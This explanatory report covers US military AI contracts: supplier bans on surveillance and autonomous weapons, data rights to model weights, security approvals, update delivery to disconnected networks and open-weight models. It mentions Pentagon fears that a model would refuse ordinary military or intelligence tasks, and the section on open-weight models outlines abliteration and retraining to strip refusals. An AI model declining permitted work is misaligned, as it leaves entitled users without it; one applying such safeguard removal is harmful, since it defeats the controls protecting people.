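"Published" means the company released the information itself. Nobody outside the agreement can check OpenAI's excerpts against the full contract, and the terms may have changed. Warren asked whether OpenAI's May 1 agreement used the same language as the one it described in February.

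### A supplier's own ban and a restatement of the law

Anthropic's restrictions, which Pentagon officials called a veto, prohibited two uses even if they were legal. If the Pentagon had used Claude for mass surveillance of Americans, Anthropic could have ended its service or sued for breach of contract by showing only that the surveillance took place. A legal opinion that the program was lawful would not have been a defense.

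Much of OpenAI's February contract language restates existing law. The Pentagon promised to handle private information in line with the Fourth Amendment and the surveillance statutes, and not to carry out "unconstrained monitoring" of Americans' private information "as consistent with these authorities". To prove a breach of these terms, OpenAI would have to show that the Pentagon had acted illegally. The government's lawyers would already have approved the program, possibly in secret, and a court might never see the facts.

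A contract term that only restates the law still helps the supplier. A company usually can't sue the government for violating someone else's privacy. But if the government has promised in a contract to obey privacy law, the company at least has grounds to stop supplying the model when it finds a violation.

OpenAI's weapons clause has a similar weakness. It bars the system from independently directing autonomous weapons only "where law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control". Without such a requirement, the clause doesn't apply, so it is narrower than OpenAI's public promise that its technology would not direct autonomous weapons. OpenAI argued that the model's location covers this gap, because a fully autonomous weapon would need a model on the device itself. Keeping the model off the device makes this use harder, but a weapon with a reliable data link could in principle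 take instructions from a model in a data center.

OpenAI also said that its contract refers to the relevant laws and policies as they exist today, so later changes would not loosen the limits. The published excerpts support this only in part. They cite the January 25, 2023, version of Directive 3000.09, but only for its testing requirements. They cite the surveillance laws without dates, and a court might well read "applicable law" as the law in force at the time of use. The question soon became practical, because Trump's June memorandum gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the directive.

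On March 2, OpenAI announced additional language that comes closer to a ban independent of existing law. It prohibits "deliberate tracking, surveillance, or monitoring" of Americans, including through commercially acquired personal data. This appears to go beyond restating the law, since buying such data can be legal. However, the wording begins "consistent with applicable laws" and covers only intentional surveillance, so the Pentagon could argue that it allows analyzing Americans' data collected incidentally. OpenAI also reported the Pentagon's assurance that its intelligence agencies, such as the National Security Agency, would not use the service without a new agreement.

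A few days after its last offer to Anthropic, the Pentagon gave OpenAI written protection concerning data bought from brokers. According to Axios' unnamed source, the offer to Anthropic covered much the same subject. The two sets of terms might be compatible, because an agency can analyze purchased data without deliberately tracking an American. Warren asked Hegseth whether he had offered the other companies any terms that he did not offer Anthropic.

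Google's reported wording gives a supplier even less to enforce. "Should not be used for" sounds more like a shared intention than a duty, and the government would probably judge what oversight is "appropriate". Alex Turner, a research scientist at Google DeepMind, wrote that the company "can't veto usage" and was relying on "aspirational language with no legal restrictions". His description fits the reported passages, but the full contract might contain other protections.

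A supplier must also learn about a breach before it can act on one. Anthropic had the stronger wording, but it couldn't see how the Pentagon used its model. OpenAI accepted weaker wording but may be more likely to notice a prohibited use, because its filters can examine requests and its engineers work alongside the users. Even so, a request often doesn't reveal its purpose, and the company can't follow what officials do with an answer.

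Trump's June order threatens that advantage. A company that runs the filters on a military model can block a request, which looks much like an ability to "prevent use of" or "degrade" the system. OpenAI's right to end the contract raises the same problem. If the order covers OpenAI's deployment, the Pentagon may have to take over the filters, get OpenAI to promise not to block lawful requests, or grant a temporary exception.

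## Who holds the rights needed to run, repair and change a military model?

A lawful-use clause lets the Pentagon use a model for any legal purpose, but it doesn't let it change the model. When a model declines to summarize an intercepted message, an engineer who has its weights could retrain it to comply if the license allows it. The US military has long had the same problem with aircraft and trucks, and handles it through data rights, which are the government's licenses to use, change and share the technical information and software that contractors deliver.

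### The categories of license

The Pentagon's current rules took effect on February 1, 2026, in the Department of War's *Class Deviation—Revolutionary Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR) Overhaul Part 27*. They are interim, and the department planned to take public comment on permanent rules through 2026, according to *Warfighting at Warp Speed*, a guide by the law firm PilieroMazza.

Under these rules the contractor normally keeps ownership, and the government gets a license that the contractor cannot revoke. The license depends mainly on who paid for development:

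| License | When the government gets it | What the government may do |
|---|---|---|
| Unlimited rights | The government paid for all the development | Use, change and share the material for any purpose |
| Government purpose rights | The government and the contractor both paid | Use and change it freely inside the government, and share it outside only for government purposes |
| Limited rights (technical data) | The contractor paid for everything | Use and change it inside the government, but share it outside only in a few cases, such as emergency repair |
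| Restricted rights (software) | The contractor paid for everything | Run it on one computer at a time, make backup copies and change it, with narrow exceptions for outside contractors |
| Negotiated license | Both sides agree to different terms | Whatever the license says |

Government purpose rights cover competitive buying, so the Pentagon can give jointly funded software to a rival company and ask it to bid on the next version. These rights normally last five years and then become unlimited.

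Money a contractor charges to its general overhead counts as private, even if government contracts help cover that overhead. Officials decide who paid for each of the smallest practicable parts of the software, such as a single subroutine, so one program can carry several licenses.

With a few standard exceptions, contracting officers may not require a company to give up rights in privately funded software as a condition of winning a contract. But when choosing between bids, they may consider how a company's restrictions would affect the government. A developer can therefore refuse to license changes to its model, but it could lose the contract as a result.

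### Commercial products

These categories mostly concern products made for the government. The Pentagon generally buys commercial software under the license the seller offers the public, unless that license conflicts with procurement law or doesn't meet the department's needs. The reasoning is that private investors paid for the product and the government is one customer among many.

The rules define commercial software broadly, to include software that a company has offered to the public and versions that need only "minor modification" for the government. *Rights in Other Than Commercial Computer Software* (2025), a clause in the older rules, defines a minor modification as one that does not significantly alter the software's nongovernmental function or is of a type sellers customarily provide.

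For technical data, officials must presume that a private company paid the full cost of developing a commercial product. They need specific grounds to challenge this presumption, and a challenge can't succeed just because the company failed to respond.

The largest AI agreements may follow neither set of rules. Anthropic's 2025 agreement with the Pentagon was an "other transaction" agreement, a type of contract that Congress exempted from most procurement rules to attract companies new to defense work. The two sides negotiate data rights in these agreements, and the standard categories apply only if the contract includes them.

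### The parts of an AI system

The definitions of technical data and software predate large language models, and model weights don't fit clearly into either category. Weights are recorded numbers, so they resemble a database, and the rules exclude databases from software. But weights also determine what the system does, as a program's instructions would. If officials treated privately funded weights as technical data, the government would get limited rights and could run them on as many of its own computers as it liked. If they treated the weights as software, the government would get restricted rights and could run them on only one computer at a time unless the contract said otherwise. A large model often needs many processors working together, so the standard software license would be nearly useless.

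Developers rarely deliver the data used to train a general-purpose model, and rights in data the government never receives are of no practical use to it. Evaluation tools include test questions, scoring software and results. Prompts, including an operator's standing instructions to a model, may count as computer programs, because the rules define a program as instructions that can cause a computer to perform an operation.

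The military already has the usage logs when the model runs on a military network, but if the developer hosts it, the contract has to specify who keeps the logs and whether the developer must hand them over.

To run, repair or change a military model, the government needs both a license and a copy. Burr & Forman's *DoD Updates Guidance on Acquisition of Contractor Technical Data* describes a new Pentagon manual on ordering and managing contractors' data, which replaced one from 1993 and also covers other transaction agreements. If a contract includes the necessary clause, officials have up to three years after accepting the work to order material they forgot to request. This option covers only material the contractor first created under the contract, so it would not cover a commercial model's original weights.

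### A commercial model fine-tuned with Army money

Suppose the Army licenses a commercial language model and runs it on its own network. It then pays the developer to fine-tune the model (train it further on a smaller, specialized set of examples) to diagnose faults in trucks. The license lets the Army run the original model but not change or transfer it. The Army's contract uses the standard data rights clauses and requires the developer to deliver everything it makes under the contract.

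| Part | Who paid | May the Army change it or train with it? | May the Army move it or give it to another company? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original weights | Developer | No, under this license | No, under this license |
| Original training data | Developer | No, the Army has no copy | No |
| Truck repair records | Army | Yes | Yes |
| Training examples written under the contract | Army | Yes | Yes |
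| Fine-tuned model | Both | Disputed | Disputed |
| Test questions and results produced under the contract | Army | Yes | Yes |
| Developer's standard testing software | Developer | Only as its license allows | Only as its license allows |
| Prompts written by soldiers, or by the developer under the contract | Army | Yes | Yes |
| Logs on the Army's network | Army | Yes | Yes |

The fine-tuned model is hard to classify. The developer would argue that it is still a commercial product, since civilian mechanics also diagnose trucks and AI companies routinely fine-tune models for customers. If that is right, the developer's license covers the new version too, and the Army has paid for a model that it can't change. The argument would be weaker for a model fine-tuned to rank military targets.

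If the new version is not commercial, the Army's rights depend on how the developer made it. Some fine-tuning produces an adapter, a small separate file of extra weights that works alongside the original model. The Army paid for all of the adapter, so it would have unlimited rights in it and could give it to anyone. But an adapter works only with the model it was made for, so another company would need its own license for the original model to use it.

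Other fine-tuning changes numbers throughout the original file. Nobody can then separate the part the Army paid for, which suggests that the whole model counts as jointly funded and that the government gets government purpose rights in all of it. The developer would reply that the original was finished before the contract began, and that a modest training run should not give the government rights in a product that cost far more to build. Both positions are reasonable, and the rules don't clearly settle which one applies to software. For technical data about commercial products, the rules apply the standard rights to any portion that government money helped develop and the seller's terms to the rest.

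The Army could avoid the dispute by negotiating rights to the fine-tuned version before signing the contract. Even without those rights, it could take its records, examples, tests and prompts to a competitor and fine-tune another model, which would make the developer easier to replace.

### The August 2025 guide

The Pentagon advised its buyers to deal with these questions early. In April 2025 it published the *Intellectual Property Guidebook for DoD Acquisition*, and in August it added a fifteen-page supplement on AI. The lawyer Roland Trope analyzed the supplement in *When Deft Hands Are Needed*, published in *Business Law Today*, and counted nine references to retraining.

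The supplement's possible aims include maintaining a system without depending on the contractor, retraining models on new data, letting other companies modify them, moving them between platforms, and protecting privately developed technology. Where a program expects to retrain or move a model, the Pentagon told officials to plan how to secure rights to the "training data, model weights, and supporting documentation". It noted that the government's ability to maintain a model and change its behavior depends on the weights, and warned that buying AI as a service can complicate matters.

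Military buyers have often neglected this kind of planning. The DoD Office of Inspector General (2025) reported that three of four Air Force programs it reviewed could not show how they had defined and validated the data they needed. Pentagon guidance had not required them to keep such records.

Trope found a gap in the supplement, which did not say who would do the retraining. It could be the developer, the Pentagon or a competitor, and each would need different rights. He worried that the Pentagon could retrain a model bought for aerial reconnaissance to choose targets for an armed drone, against the developer's understanding of the deal. Retraining could remove the model's tendency to refuse this task, but it would not cancel a written ban in the contract.

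He also argued that the Pentagon contradicted its own guide within five months. Under the guide, officials were supposed to explain "not only what the Government wants, but why", and to tie their requests to operational goals. In early 2026 the Pentagon instead threatened Anthropic. It did not accuse the company of breaching its contract or use the usual remedies, such as ending the contract for the government's convenience.

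The criticism is strongest on method, because the Pentagon defended its demand on principle, without tying it to a particular operation. The contradiction is smaller in substance, because the guidebook was about rights in the technology and the dispute was about permitted uses. The guidebook also binds the department less than a regulation would. *DoD Releases Long-Awaited Intellectual Property Guidebook for Acquisition* (2025), an alert from the law firm Wiley, explained that the April guidebook created no new law.

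The Pentagon feared that Anthropic would train future versions of Claude to refuse military work. The guide might have led it to a better response, seeking the right to retrain Claude so that it could remove such refusals itself. There is no sign that the Pentagon asked for this right, and Anthropic might well have rejected that request too.

### The military right to repair

Soldiers often can't repair their own equipment because the manufacturer controls the manuals, diagnostic software or parts. In 2006, the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported that the Army and Air Force lacked rights to technical data for systems including the C-17 and F-22 aircraft and armored Humvees, and had to change their maintenance plans. Some C-17 suppliers declined to provide data the Air Force needed to build up its own repair work. The auditors advised the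 Pentagon to secure data rights early, when it has the most bargaining power.

Supporters of a military right to repair want manufacturers to provide parts, tools and technical information on fair terms. In April 2025, Hegseth ordered the Army to seek to add repair provisions to its existing contracts and to include them in new ones. That July, Senator Warren and a Republican colleague, Tim Sheehy, introduced the Warrior Right to Repair Act, which would have required contractors to give the military fair access to repair materials. The House and Senate both put repair provisions in their versions of the annual defense bill, but negotiators dropped them from the final text in December 2025, after defense industry groups opposed them.

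The Pentagon's February 2026 rules kept the older rules' narrow exceptions for privately funded software held under restricted rights. Outside contractors may modify this software for emergency repairs or "urgent tactical situations". The exceptions might cover fixing a faulty model in wartime, but only if the model counts as noncommercial software and the military holds the weights.

Repairing a truck restores it to its original condition, but a model's weights don't wear out, so reinstalling the original file would leave any fault in place. If a model misreads a new type of vehicle, an engineer has to change the model or work around the fault with new prompts, filters or reference material. Changing the model requires its weights, suitable training examples, computing power and tests to check that the change hasn't caused new errors.

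For noncommercial equipment, the government gets unlimited rights in the data needed for operation, maintenance and training, but "training" here means teaching people. The rules also exclude detailed manufacturing data, and a developer would probably argue that its method of training a model is the equivalent for AI. A right to repair written for physical equipment could therefore give the military a model's user manual but not the means to correct the model.

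### The suppliers' case

Developers have more to lose from sharing weights than a truck maker has from sharing a repair manual, because anyone with the weights has a working copy of the product, while a competitor with the manual still needs a factory. According to Trope, AI companies often keep the model or its training data hidden as a trade secret, and many might decline to bid if the Pentagon demanded an unrestricted right to retrain the model. A thief or a careless contractor could also expose a model that the developer's civilian business depends on.

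Investors pay for most of a general-purpose model's development, and they would have less reason to if one government contract let officials give the model to competitors. The time limit on government purpose rights adds to the problem, because after five years the government could also share the model for commercial use. A model that old may have little commercial value, but some of the techniques used to build it could still be useful to a rival.

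Modifying a model also creates safety risks. Further training can weaken its refusals or make it worse at tasks nobody meant to change, and the developer's tests cover only the version it delivered. If a modified copy misidentified a target, the public might blame the developer. The developer could reasonably ask the military to test each modified version, record who made it and accept responsibility for its errors.

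The trade-secret argument is weaker when the weights are already on a classified network, as they are with Claude Gov, because military engineers could retrain that copy without showing it to anyone else. Modification is still risky, but the military has to weigh that risk against the risk of waiting for the developer to replace a faulty model.

The Pentagon could negotiate a license that lets its own staff retrain the model on a closed network and bars them from sharing the weights or the changed version. For urgent faults, it could also pay the developer to retrain the model by a fixed deadline, which would protect the developer's secrets better but leave the military dependent on the company.

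## Why are a supplier's updates hard to deliver to military networks?

Even if a developer meets the Pentagon's deadline for retraining a faulty model, soldiers can't use the corrected version until an official approves it for their network and someone delivers it there. Approval slows updates across the Defense Department. Delivery is hardest for ships, aircraft, forward bases and air-gapped networks, which may have no connection to the supplier for months, or ever.

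### Authority to operate

An authority to operate is an official's formal approval to run a system on a government network at an accepted level of risk. Every Pentagon system needs one. *Outpaced* (Carroll, 2026), a study for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, explains that the official judges not only the software but also how particular people will use it, under particular procedures, for a particular mission. A unit that wants the same software for a different mission needs a separate approval.

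The steps come from the Risk Management Framework, which the National Institute of Standards and Technology wrote to help federal agencies comply with information security law. A program manager starts by finding an authorizing official, the senior leader with power to approve that kind of system. This can take months, because the Air Force alone has had more than two dozen such officials and there is no complete directory of them. The manager then rates how sensitive the system's information is and picks matching security requirements from a catalog of more than 1,000. Most military systems have to meet several hundred.

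Next, the contractor installs the protections, such as firewalls and encryption, and uploads evidence that they are in place. Assessors review the evidence and may inspect the system. Contractors can do this assessment, but only a government official can accept the remaining risk. An approval can last up to three years, although a program with one year of funding may be approved for only one year. The program must then monitor the system for as long as it runs.

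Authorizing officials have reasons to be slow. They are held responsible for data breaches but not for late software, so asking for another document is safer for them than signing an approval. Some oversee hundreds of systems with a handful of staff. Officials may also worry that a program will stop improving its security once approved, since withholding approval is their main way of enforcing the rules.

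Language models make approval harder. Few assessors understand both the approval process and the technology, and Carroll expects the shortage to get worse with AI. Some of the evidence assessors usually request may be impossible to produce for a model. Systems that handle raw intelligence usually need another approval from the intelligence agencies, which have their own officials and paperwork.

### How long approval takes

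Carroll searched public and internal government records for official approval times and found none, either for the whole process or for its stages. Published claims vary partly because program managers count from the contract award, while authorizing officials count from the day they receive a complete application.

A cybersecurity firm that has assessed federal systems since 2016 found in an internal survey of 20 projects that the longest approval took 36 months. More than half of the projects lost time waiting for login credentials or access to official websites. For projects that took over a year, the reported causes of delay included requirements that were unclear or that they couldn't obtain. Twenty projects from one firm can't represent the whole government. Carroll also reports that at least one program at the Defense Innovation Unit, the Pentagon office that brings in commercial technology,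 faced a backlog of more than a year.

Some programs advertise approval in 90 days, or even one day. Carroll found that nearly all such claims come from programs that had already built automated testing and a working relationship with an official. Programs can also build on a platform the government has already approved, such as the Air Force's Platform One or Palantir's Foundry. The platform can meet more than 80 percent of the security requirements for software designed to run on it.

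Established suppliers therefore have a large advantage over newcomers, which works against the Pentagon's wish to avoid depending on one company. A rival model may be ready long before anyone is allowed to use it, so slow approvals can prolong a lead like the one Claude had in top-secret work.

### Cloud security levels

A supplier that hosts a model in the cloud also has to satisfy the Defense Information Systems Agency (DISA), which runs much of the Pentagon's shared computing. DISA's *Cloud Computing Mission Owner Security Requirements Guide* (2025) sorts unclassified and classified work into four Impact Levels:

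| Impact Level | Information | Main conditions |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | Unclassified and not controlled, including public information | Users connect over the internet, behind the cloud company's ordinary protections |
| 4 | Controlled unclassified information | Traffic passes through a Pentagon access point, and foreign staff of the cloud company have no access |
| 5 | Controlled information that needs more protection, and unclassified national security systems | As for Level 4, with stricter security requirements |
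| 6 | Classified information up to Secret | Only Pentagon or federal government clouds, standing alone or connected to Secret networks |

Level 5 requires physical separation from customers outside the federal government, according to Microsoft's *Department of Defense (DoD) Impact Level 5 (IL5)*, which cites an older edition of the rules. DISA issued a newer edition in December 2025, according to Knox Systems' *DoD Cloud Computing SRG*. Systems above Secret follow other rules. Anthropic's June 2025 approval for Levels 4 and 5 did not clear Claude for classified work, which needed separate approval.

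When a cloud service meets the requirements for a level, DISA grants it a provisional authorization, which confirms that the service is secure enough to host military work. A unit still needs an authority to operate before it can use the service, although it can reuse the evidence DISA collected. Carroll wrote that program managers and contractors often mistake the provisional authorization for blanket permission.

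Because of the restriction on staff, a developer with engineers in several countries can't simply give its usual team access to a Level 5 service to update a model. Someone with the right nationality has to do the work, and the developer may have few such people who know the model well.

### Approving a new version of a model

Under the Department of Defense's *DoD Artificial Intelligence Cybersecurity Risk Management Tailoring Guide* (2025), the system that hosts a model needs an authority to operate, but the model itself needs only a lighter security assessment. Cybersecurity staff scan the model for vulnerabilities and record where it came from, how its developer trained it and how it performed in testing. They add this evidence to the host system's file.

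Putting a new model on an approved system will "typically not require a new system authorization", but the authorizing official decides. If the new model changes the system's risks, the system should get a new authorization. For example, an official might readily accept a successor that summarizes documents slightly better, but want a full review of one that can also send email or run other software. The Pentagon has no single standard for how much evidence is enough.

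Carroll found the same uncertainty in the rules for software updates generally. A program may have to send "significant" changes back to the official, but the rules don't define "significant" precisely. A manager can interpret the rules generously and install an update, risking trouble later, or hold it for months while people in the field work without the fix. Carroll quoted a former intelligence officer who said that critical fixes had been "sitting on the shelf waiting to go through the ATO process." The officer believed that the software had contributed to civilian deaths. That is one person's judgment, and the account lacks enough detail to check, but it shows why some people in the military regard slow approval as a danger in itself.

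The security assessment also leaves out much of what a commander would want to know. The tailoring guide does not set performance standards, and authorizing officials should consider the results of performance tests but are not responsible for how well a model works. A new version could be secure and still decline more military requests than the previous one. The Pentagon's AI specialists would have to catch that change in their own evaluations. Judge Lin relied on this kind of testing when she found little danger in Anthropic's updates.

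### Continuous authorization

The Pentagon has tried to avoid repeated approvals by offering continuous authorization. An official approves how a program builds, tests and monitors software, and the program can then release updates without a new approval each time. The program has to show, among other things, that it constantly monitors the system and actively defends it against attack. As of July 2025, the Pentagon had not yet set the criteria that AI systems would have to meet.

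That September it announced a replacement for the Risk Management Framework, the Cybersecurity Risk Management Construct. Katie Arrington, then the Pentagon's acting chief information officer, had said she was "blowing up" the old framework. In its announcement, the Department of War complained of "static checklists" and promised a "constant ATO posture". The construct has five phases (design, build, test, onboard and operate) and ten principles, including automation and the reuse of assessments from other parts of the military. Automated monitoring starts when a system goes into use.

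Shery Thomas, an information technology officer at Navy Installations Command, thought the hardest part of the new approach would be getting people to stop thinking in terms of a three-year approval, according to GovCIO Media & Research's *New DOW Cyber Construct Aims for ‘Machine-Speed’ Defense*. He had reason to expect resistance, since continuous monitoring became a formal requirement in 2014 and Carroll reported in August 2026 that programs still rarely achieve it. The Department of War's online library still listed the old framework's instruction in July 2026, but that doesn't prove the new approach has stalled, because the Pentagon may keep the older rules while it rewrites them.

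Continuous authorization suits a model in a well-connected data center, but it is much harder for a copy on a ship or a remote base, because officials elsewhere can't monitor a system that sends them no data. The tailoring guide lets an official accept the risk of leaving an AI system unmonitored if the reasons are recorded. Staff at the site can also monitor it locally, but they need the skills and the time.

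### The thirty-day target

Hegseth wants new models in use much sooner than a first approval may allow. In the Department of War's January 2026 strategy memorandum, he told its AI office to arrange with suppliers for the latest models to be available "within 30 days of public release", and made this a primary criterion for choosing models in future. He wrote that the department "cannot be working off models that are months or years old" and listed authorities to operate among the obstacles it had to remove. He also created a Barrier Removal Board, which meets monthly and can waive requirements that don't come from statute.

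The 30 days are not directly comparable with the survey's 36 months, which included first approvals for whole systems. Thirty days looks possible for a platform like GenAI.mil if the host system is already approved and its official accepts a light assessment. But Hegseth also asked for rapid updates "across all echelons", which would include units far from any data center. He ordered monthly reports on deployment speed for seven priority projects, so the Pentagon should eventually have better figures than Carroll could find.

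The target also limits the time for testing, which is the Pentagon's main protection against a flawed or unexpectedly restrictive model. Hegseth accepted this risk in the memorandum, writing that moving too slowly is a greater danger than "imperfect alignment", meaning that models don't always behave as people intend. His argument is strongest for office work and cyber defense, where an enemy with a better model could quickly gain an advantage and a person can check many of the answers. It is weaker for targeting, where a new model's mistakes could kill people before anyone noticed a pattern.

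The Pentagon's one-month target runs from the day the developer releases a model to the public, so the developer partly controls the deadline. If a developer releases a model only to selected customers, the month may never begin. Anthropic also trains a separate version, Claude Gov, for classified work, and if preparing a government version takes longer than a month, the Pentagon must either miss its target or use a commercial model that may refuse ordinary intelligence tasks.

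A demand for fast updates is compatible with Trump's June 2026 order against material changes that the government hasn't approved, as long as the supplier offers each new version promptly and the government decides when to install it. This suits a buyer that fears both falling behind and unexpected changes in a model's behavior. But it is demanding for the supplier, which has to keep pace with the civilian market even though the government may not install a finished version for months.

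### Networks with no link home

The owner of an air-gapped data center deliberately keeps it disconnected from outside networks. The center may have plenty of computing power and a permanent staff, so its main difficulty is bringing new files in safely. A ship's crew or a forward unit usually wants a connection but can't rely on having one.

Most ships at sea depend on satellite links, and the crew shares the capacity among orders, intelligence, logistics and personal messages. An enemy can jam a link by transmitting radio noise on the frequencies the ship's receiver uses, so that it can't pick out the real signal. This may slow the connection or cut it. A crew may also switch off its own transmitters, because an enemy can use their signals to find the ship. Aircraft and ground units have similar problems and carry less equipment.

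If the model runs in a distant data center, its users lose it when the link fails. OpenAI's February agreement with the Pentagon kept its models in the cloud and off devices in the field, which gives the company more control but leaves a jammed unit without the model. A unit that needs AI under jamming has to carry the weights and processors. Large models need more processors and electricity than a vehicle or small aircraft can usually spare, so the unit may have to run a smaller, less capable model than its headquarters uses.

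Several companies sell products that work on disconnected networks. Google offers a version of its cloud that runs on a customer's premises with no connection to Google, and it added its Gemini models to this version in 2025. Microsoft put OpenAI's GPT-4 on an isolated cloud for US intelligence agencies in 2024. Palantir's Apollo software helps a customer deliver and track updates across many sites, including air-gapped ones. The Pentagon buys much of its cloud computing through the Joint Warfighting Cloud Capability, a set of contracts it awarded to Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle in 2022. The contracts cover every classification level and extend to units in the field, which the military calls "the edge". Hegseth promised in his January memorandum to spend heavily on computing "from datacenters to the edge".

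Models used in the field still need approval. Staff add a model's security evidence to the portable device's file if the device has its own authority to operate, or to the larger system's file if the Pentagon approved the device as part of one. Weapons that use AI must go through the traditional approval process and comply with the directive on autonomous weapons.

### Moving an update by hand or one way

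The simplest way to update a model on a closed network is to physically carry in the new version. Staff download the weights to a computer outside the network, scan the files for malicious software and copy them to an encrypted drive. A courier with the right clearance takes the drive to the site, where a technician checks the supplier's digital signature to confirm that nobody altered the files on the way. The technician tests the model on a separate machine before anyone relies on it, and keeps the old version in case the new one fails.

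Some closed networks receive files through a data diode, a device that lets information travel in only one direction. The sending side may have a light transmitter and the receiving side only a light receiver, so the receiving network physically can't send anything back. A diode protects secrets and removes the need for a courier, but the sender gets no confirmation that the file arrived intact. Operators therefore often send files more than once or add extra data that lets the receiver repair errors.

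With either route, the developer can't tell whether the site installed the model or see logs that might reveal a fault unless the government chooses to share that information. An operator who notices odd behavior can report it through official channels, but may have to leave out the classified details that would help an engineer reproduce the problem.

Large updates are also slow to send. A model with 400 billion weights, stored at one byte each, takes up about 400 gigabytes. Sending it over a satellite link at 10 megabits per second would take almost four days, even with no interruptions or other traffic. The whole model fits on a pocket-sized drive, so waiting until a ship is in port may be quicker than sending the update to sea.

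### Licenses that need contact with the supplier

Much commercial software regularly checks with its maker's servers that the customer still has a valid license, and it may stop working if it can't reach them for long enough. This protects the maker against unpaid use, and customers with a steady internet connection hardly notice it.

If a ship's communications were jammed, the same check could disable a model that the navy had paid for in full, because the software can't distinguish a customer who stopped paying from one whose connection was cut by an enemy. An adversary who knew about the check would have another reason to jam the ship, since a long enough interruption would also shut down the model. The check would also need a regular connection out of a classified network, which the network's security staff would refuse to allow.

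A license that expires on a fixed date needs no contact with the supplier, but it can still run out during an operation. It would also be hard to reconcile with Trump's June order, since the expiry would disable a system that missions depend on. The supplier can instead protect its income by charging for a set number of machines, asking for periodic written reports, or suing if the government uses the model beyond the contract. These methods depend on the customer's honesty, but the government is easier to find and sue than most software pirates.

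Expiry dates would improve safety in one way, by forcing sites to retire old models. A warning could achieve some of this without the danger. After a model's review date, the software could show users a notice that the model was out of date and log this for the authorizing official, while the model kept running.

### Version drift

Version drift happens when sites that are supposed to use the same system end up running different versions of it. Unlike the "drift" that Under Secretary Michael warned of, it can happen without any model getting worse.

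The delays described above make some drift between sites almost certain. A headquarters might install a new model within a month, while an air-gapped center waits for its official and a ship waits for its next port call. The ship may need a smaller model anyway because it has fewer processors. Each site can also have its own prompts, filters and reference documents, all of which affect the model's answers.

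Having several versions of a model in use makes testing harder because a result applies only to the version and setup that produced it. If the Pentagon has four versions in use and three standard setups, it could have twelve combinations to test. A prompt that works with one version may produce errors or refusals with the next. Two analysts who give the same intelligence report to different versions may get conflicting summaries and may not know why.

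Ordinary software has the same problem, but engineers can often list exactly what a patch changed, whereas any part of a new model's behavior may differ from the old one's. When a site reports a fault, the developer needs to know which version the site is running, and may no longer have staff working on it. The Pentagon therefore needs its own reliable list of which version each site runs. It also has to dispose of old copies, and its tailoring guide tells organizations to account for a model's weights when they retire a system.

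Updating every site on the same day would also be dangerous, because a fault missed in testing would reach all of them at once. A planned rollout starts at a few well-staffed sites and deliberately keeps the others on the old version for a short time, so that they can learn from early problems. Hegseth's target leaves little time for this if every unit has to be up to date within 30 days.

### Old faults and untested changes

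A model that nobody can quickly replace keeps its known faults. If a developer discovers that one version regularly misreads a certain type of map coordinate, it can correct its hosted service within hours, but a copy on a closed network will keep making the mistake until the site installs a replacement. Attackers may also learn how to exploit the old version from public reports about the new one. The site's staff may not hear about either problem if the developer doesn't know they have the model.

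A warning can arrive much faster than new weights, because a few lines of text will get through a slow satellite link. Operators can then stop using the model for coordinates while they wait for the new weights. Getting the message to the right people is harder, and requires the list of versions and someone responsible for passing warnings on.

The same separation protects an operation from sudden changes. A crew that has trained with a model for three months knows many of its weaknesses, and no company can replace it overnight with a version the crew has never used. An attacker who broke into the developer's systems couldn't push a corrupted model straight to the ship either. The protection is weaker if sites rush their testing of updates to meet a deadline, because a bad version would then arrive on a drive with official approval.

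The military can choose when to accept each of these risks. It can leave a working model alone during an operation and update it afterward, or replace it early if a fault in it is more dangerous than an unfamiliar version would be. The tailoring guide advises organizations to decide in advance what would justify retraining a model, and they could do the same for installing a new one. A commander at sea would then have a rule to follow when the developer can't be reached.

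## Do open-weight models free governments from supplier control?

The developer of an open-weight model cannot cut off a government's access or update the model remotely, and may not know that the government is using it. If the government holds its own copy, this largely satisfies Trump's June 2026 order on suppliers' power to disable AI systems. But an agency that rents an open-weight model from a cloud company loses access if that company ends the service.

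The operator can also change the model without asking the developer. Engineers can retrain it to remove refusals or use a shortcut called abliteration. They record the model's internal activity on requests it refuses and requests it answers, find the pattern that goes with refusing, and edit the weights to suppress it. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government office that tests AI models, reports in its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) that open-weight models are vulnerable to this and similar methods. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026), which investigated Chinese models jointly with the select committee on the Chinese Communist Party, put the cost of stripping one strong model's safeguards at a few thousand dollars of computing.

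An unrestricted license also settles most questions about data rights, because the government already has both the weights and permission to change them.

### What the government still needs

The strongest open-weight models are very large. Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion weights, according to the investor Tunguz. Stored at one byte each, they would take almost 26 days to send over a 10-megabit-per-second satellite link. To test the smaller GLM-5.2, CAISI ran a compressed version on cloud servers with Nvidia's data-center chips. In *Qwen3.8-Flash-Next*, Willison (2026) described running a heavily compressed model with 125 billion weights on a single desktop machine. A forward unit could carry a machine like that, but not the hardware needed to run the open models that compete with the best closed ones.

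A government that downloads a model's weights also has to keep the model running, build filters, watch for misuse and test every change, work the developer's staff would otherwise do. Uren (2026) writes in *China Is Winning The Open-Weight AI War* that American models can cost up to 30 times as much as Chinese ones for the same amount of text when customers buy access online, but he notes that the House committees did not work out the cost of hosting a model privately. A military that wants a model on a classified network has to pay that cost.

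The developer also decides whether to publish the weights of the next version. Alibaba offered its most capable Qwen models only through its own services from January 2025 until 2026, when it released the weights of Qwen3.8-Max, according to *Qwen3.8-Max Lands With A Bang*. Meta published the weights of its Llama models for years, but the research institute Epoch AI lists Meta's Muse Spark, released in April 2026, as available only through the company's servers. The House committees reported that Beijing has considered restricting foreign access to China's most advanced models.

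License terms can change in the same way. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reported that Z.ai released GLM-5.3 Flash under the MIT license, which lets anyone use and modify the material. Some newer Chinese licenses require large commercial users to negotiate separate agreements. A developer usually can't impose new terms on copies already obtained under an unrestricted license, but it can attach them to the next model. The government's old copy keeps working but slowly falls behind, much like a copy of Claude on a classified network.

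### Announcements and evidence of use

Some developers have changed their terms to bring in military customers. Meta's standard policy for Llama prohibits military uses and espionage. In November 2024 the company made an exception for US national security agencies and their contractors, and soon extended it to Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. In September 2025 it added France, Germany, Italy, Japan, South Korea, NATO and the European Union's institutions. A model under the MIT license needs no such exception, because the license doesn't restrict what the model is used for.

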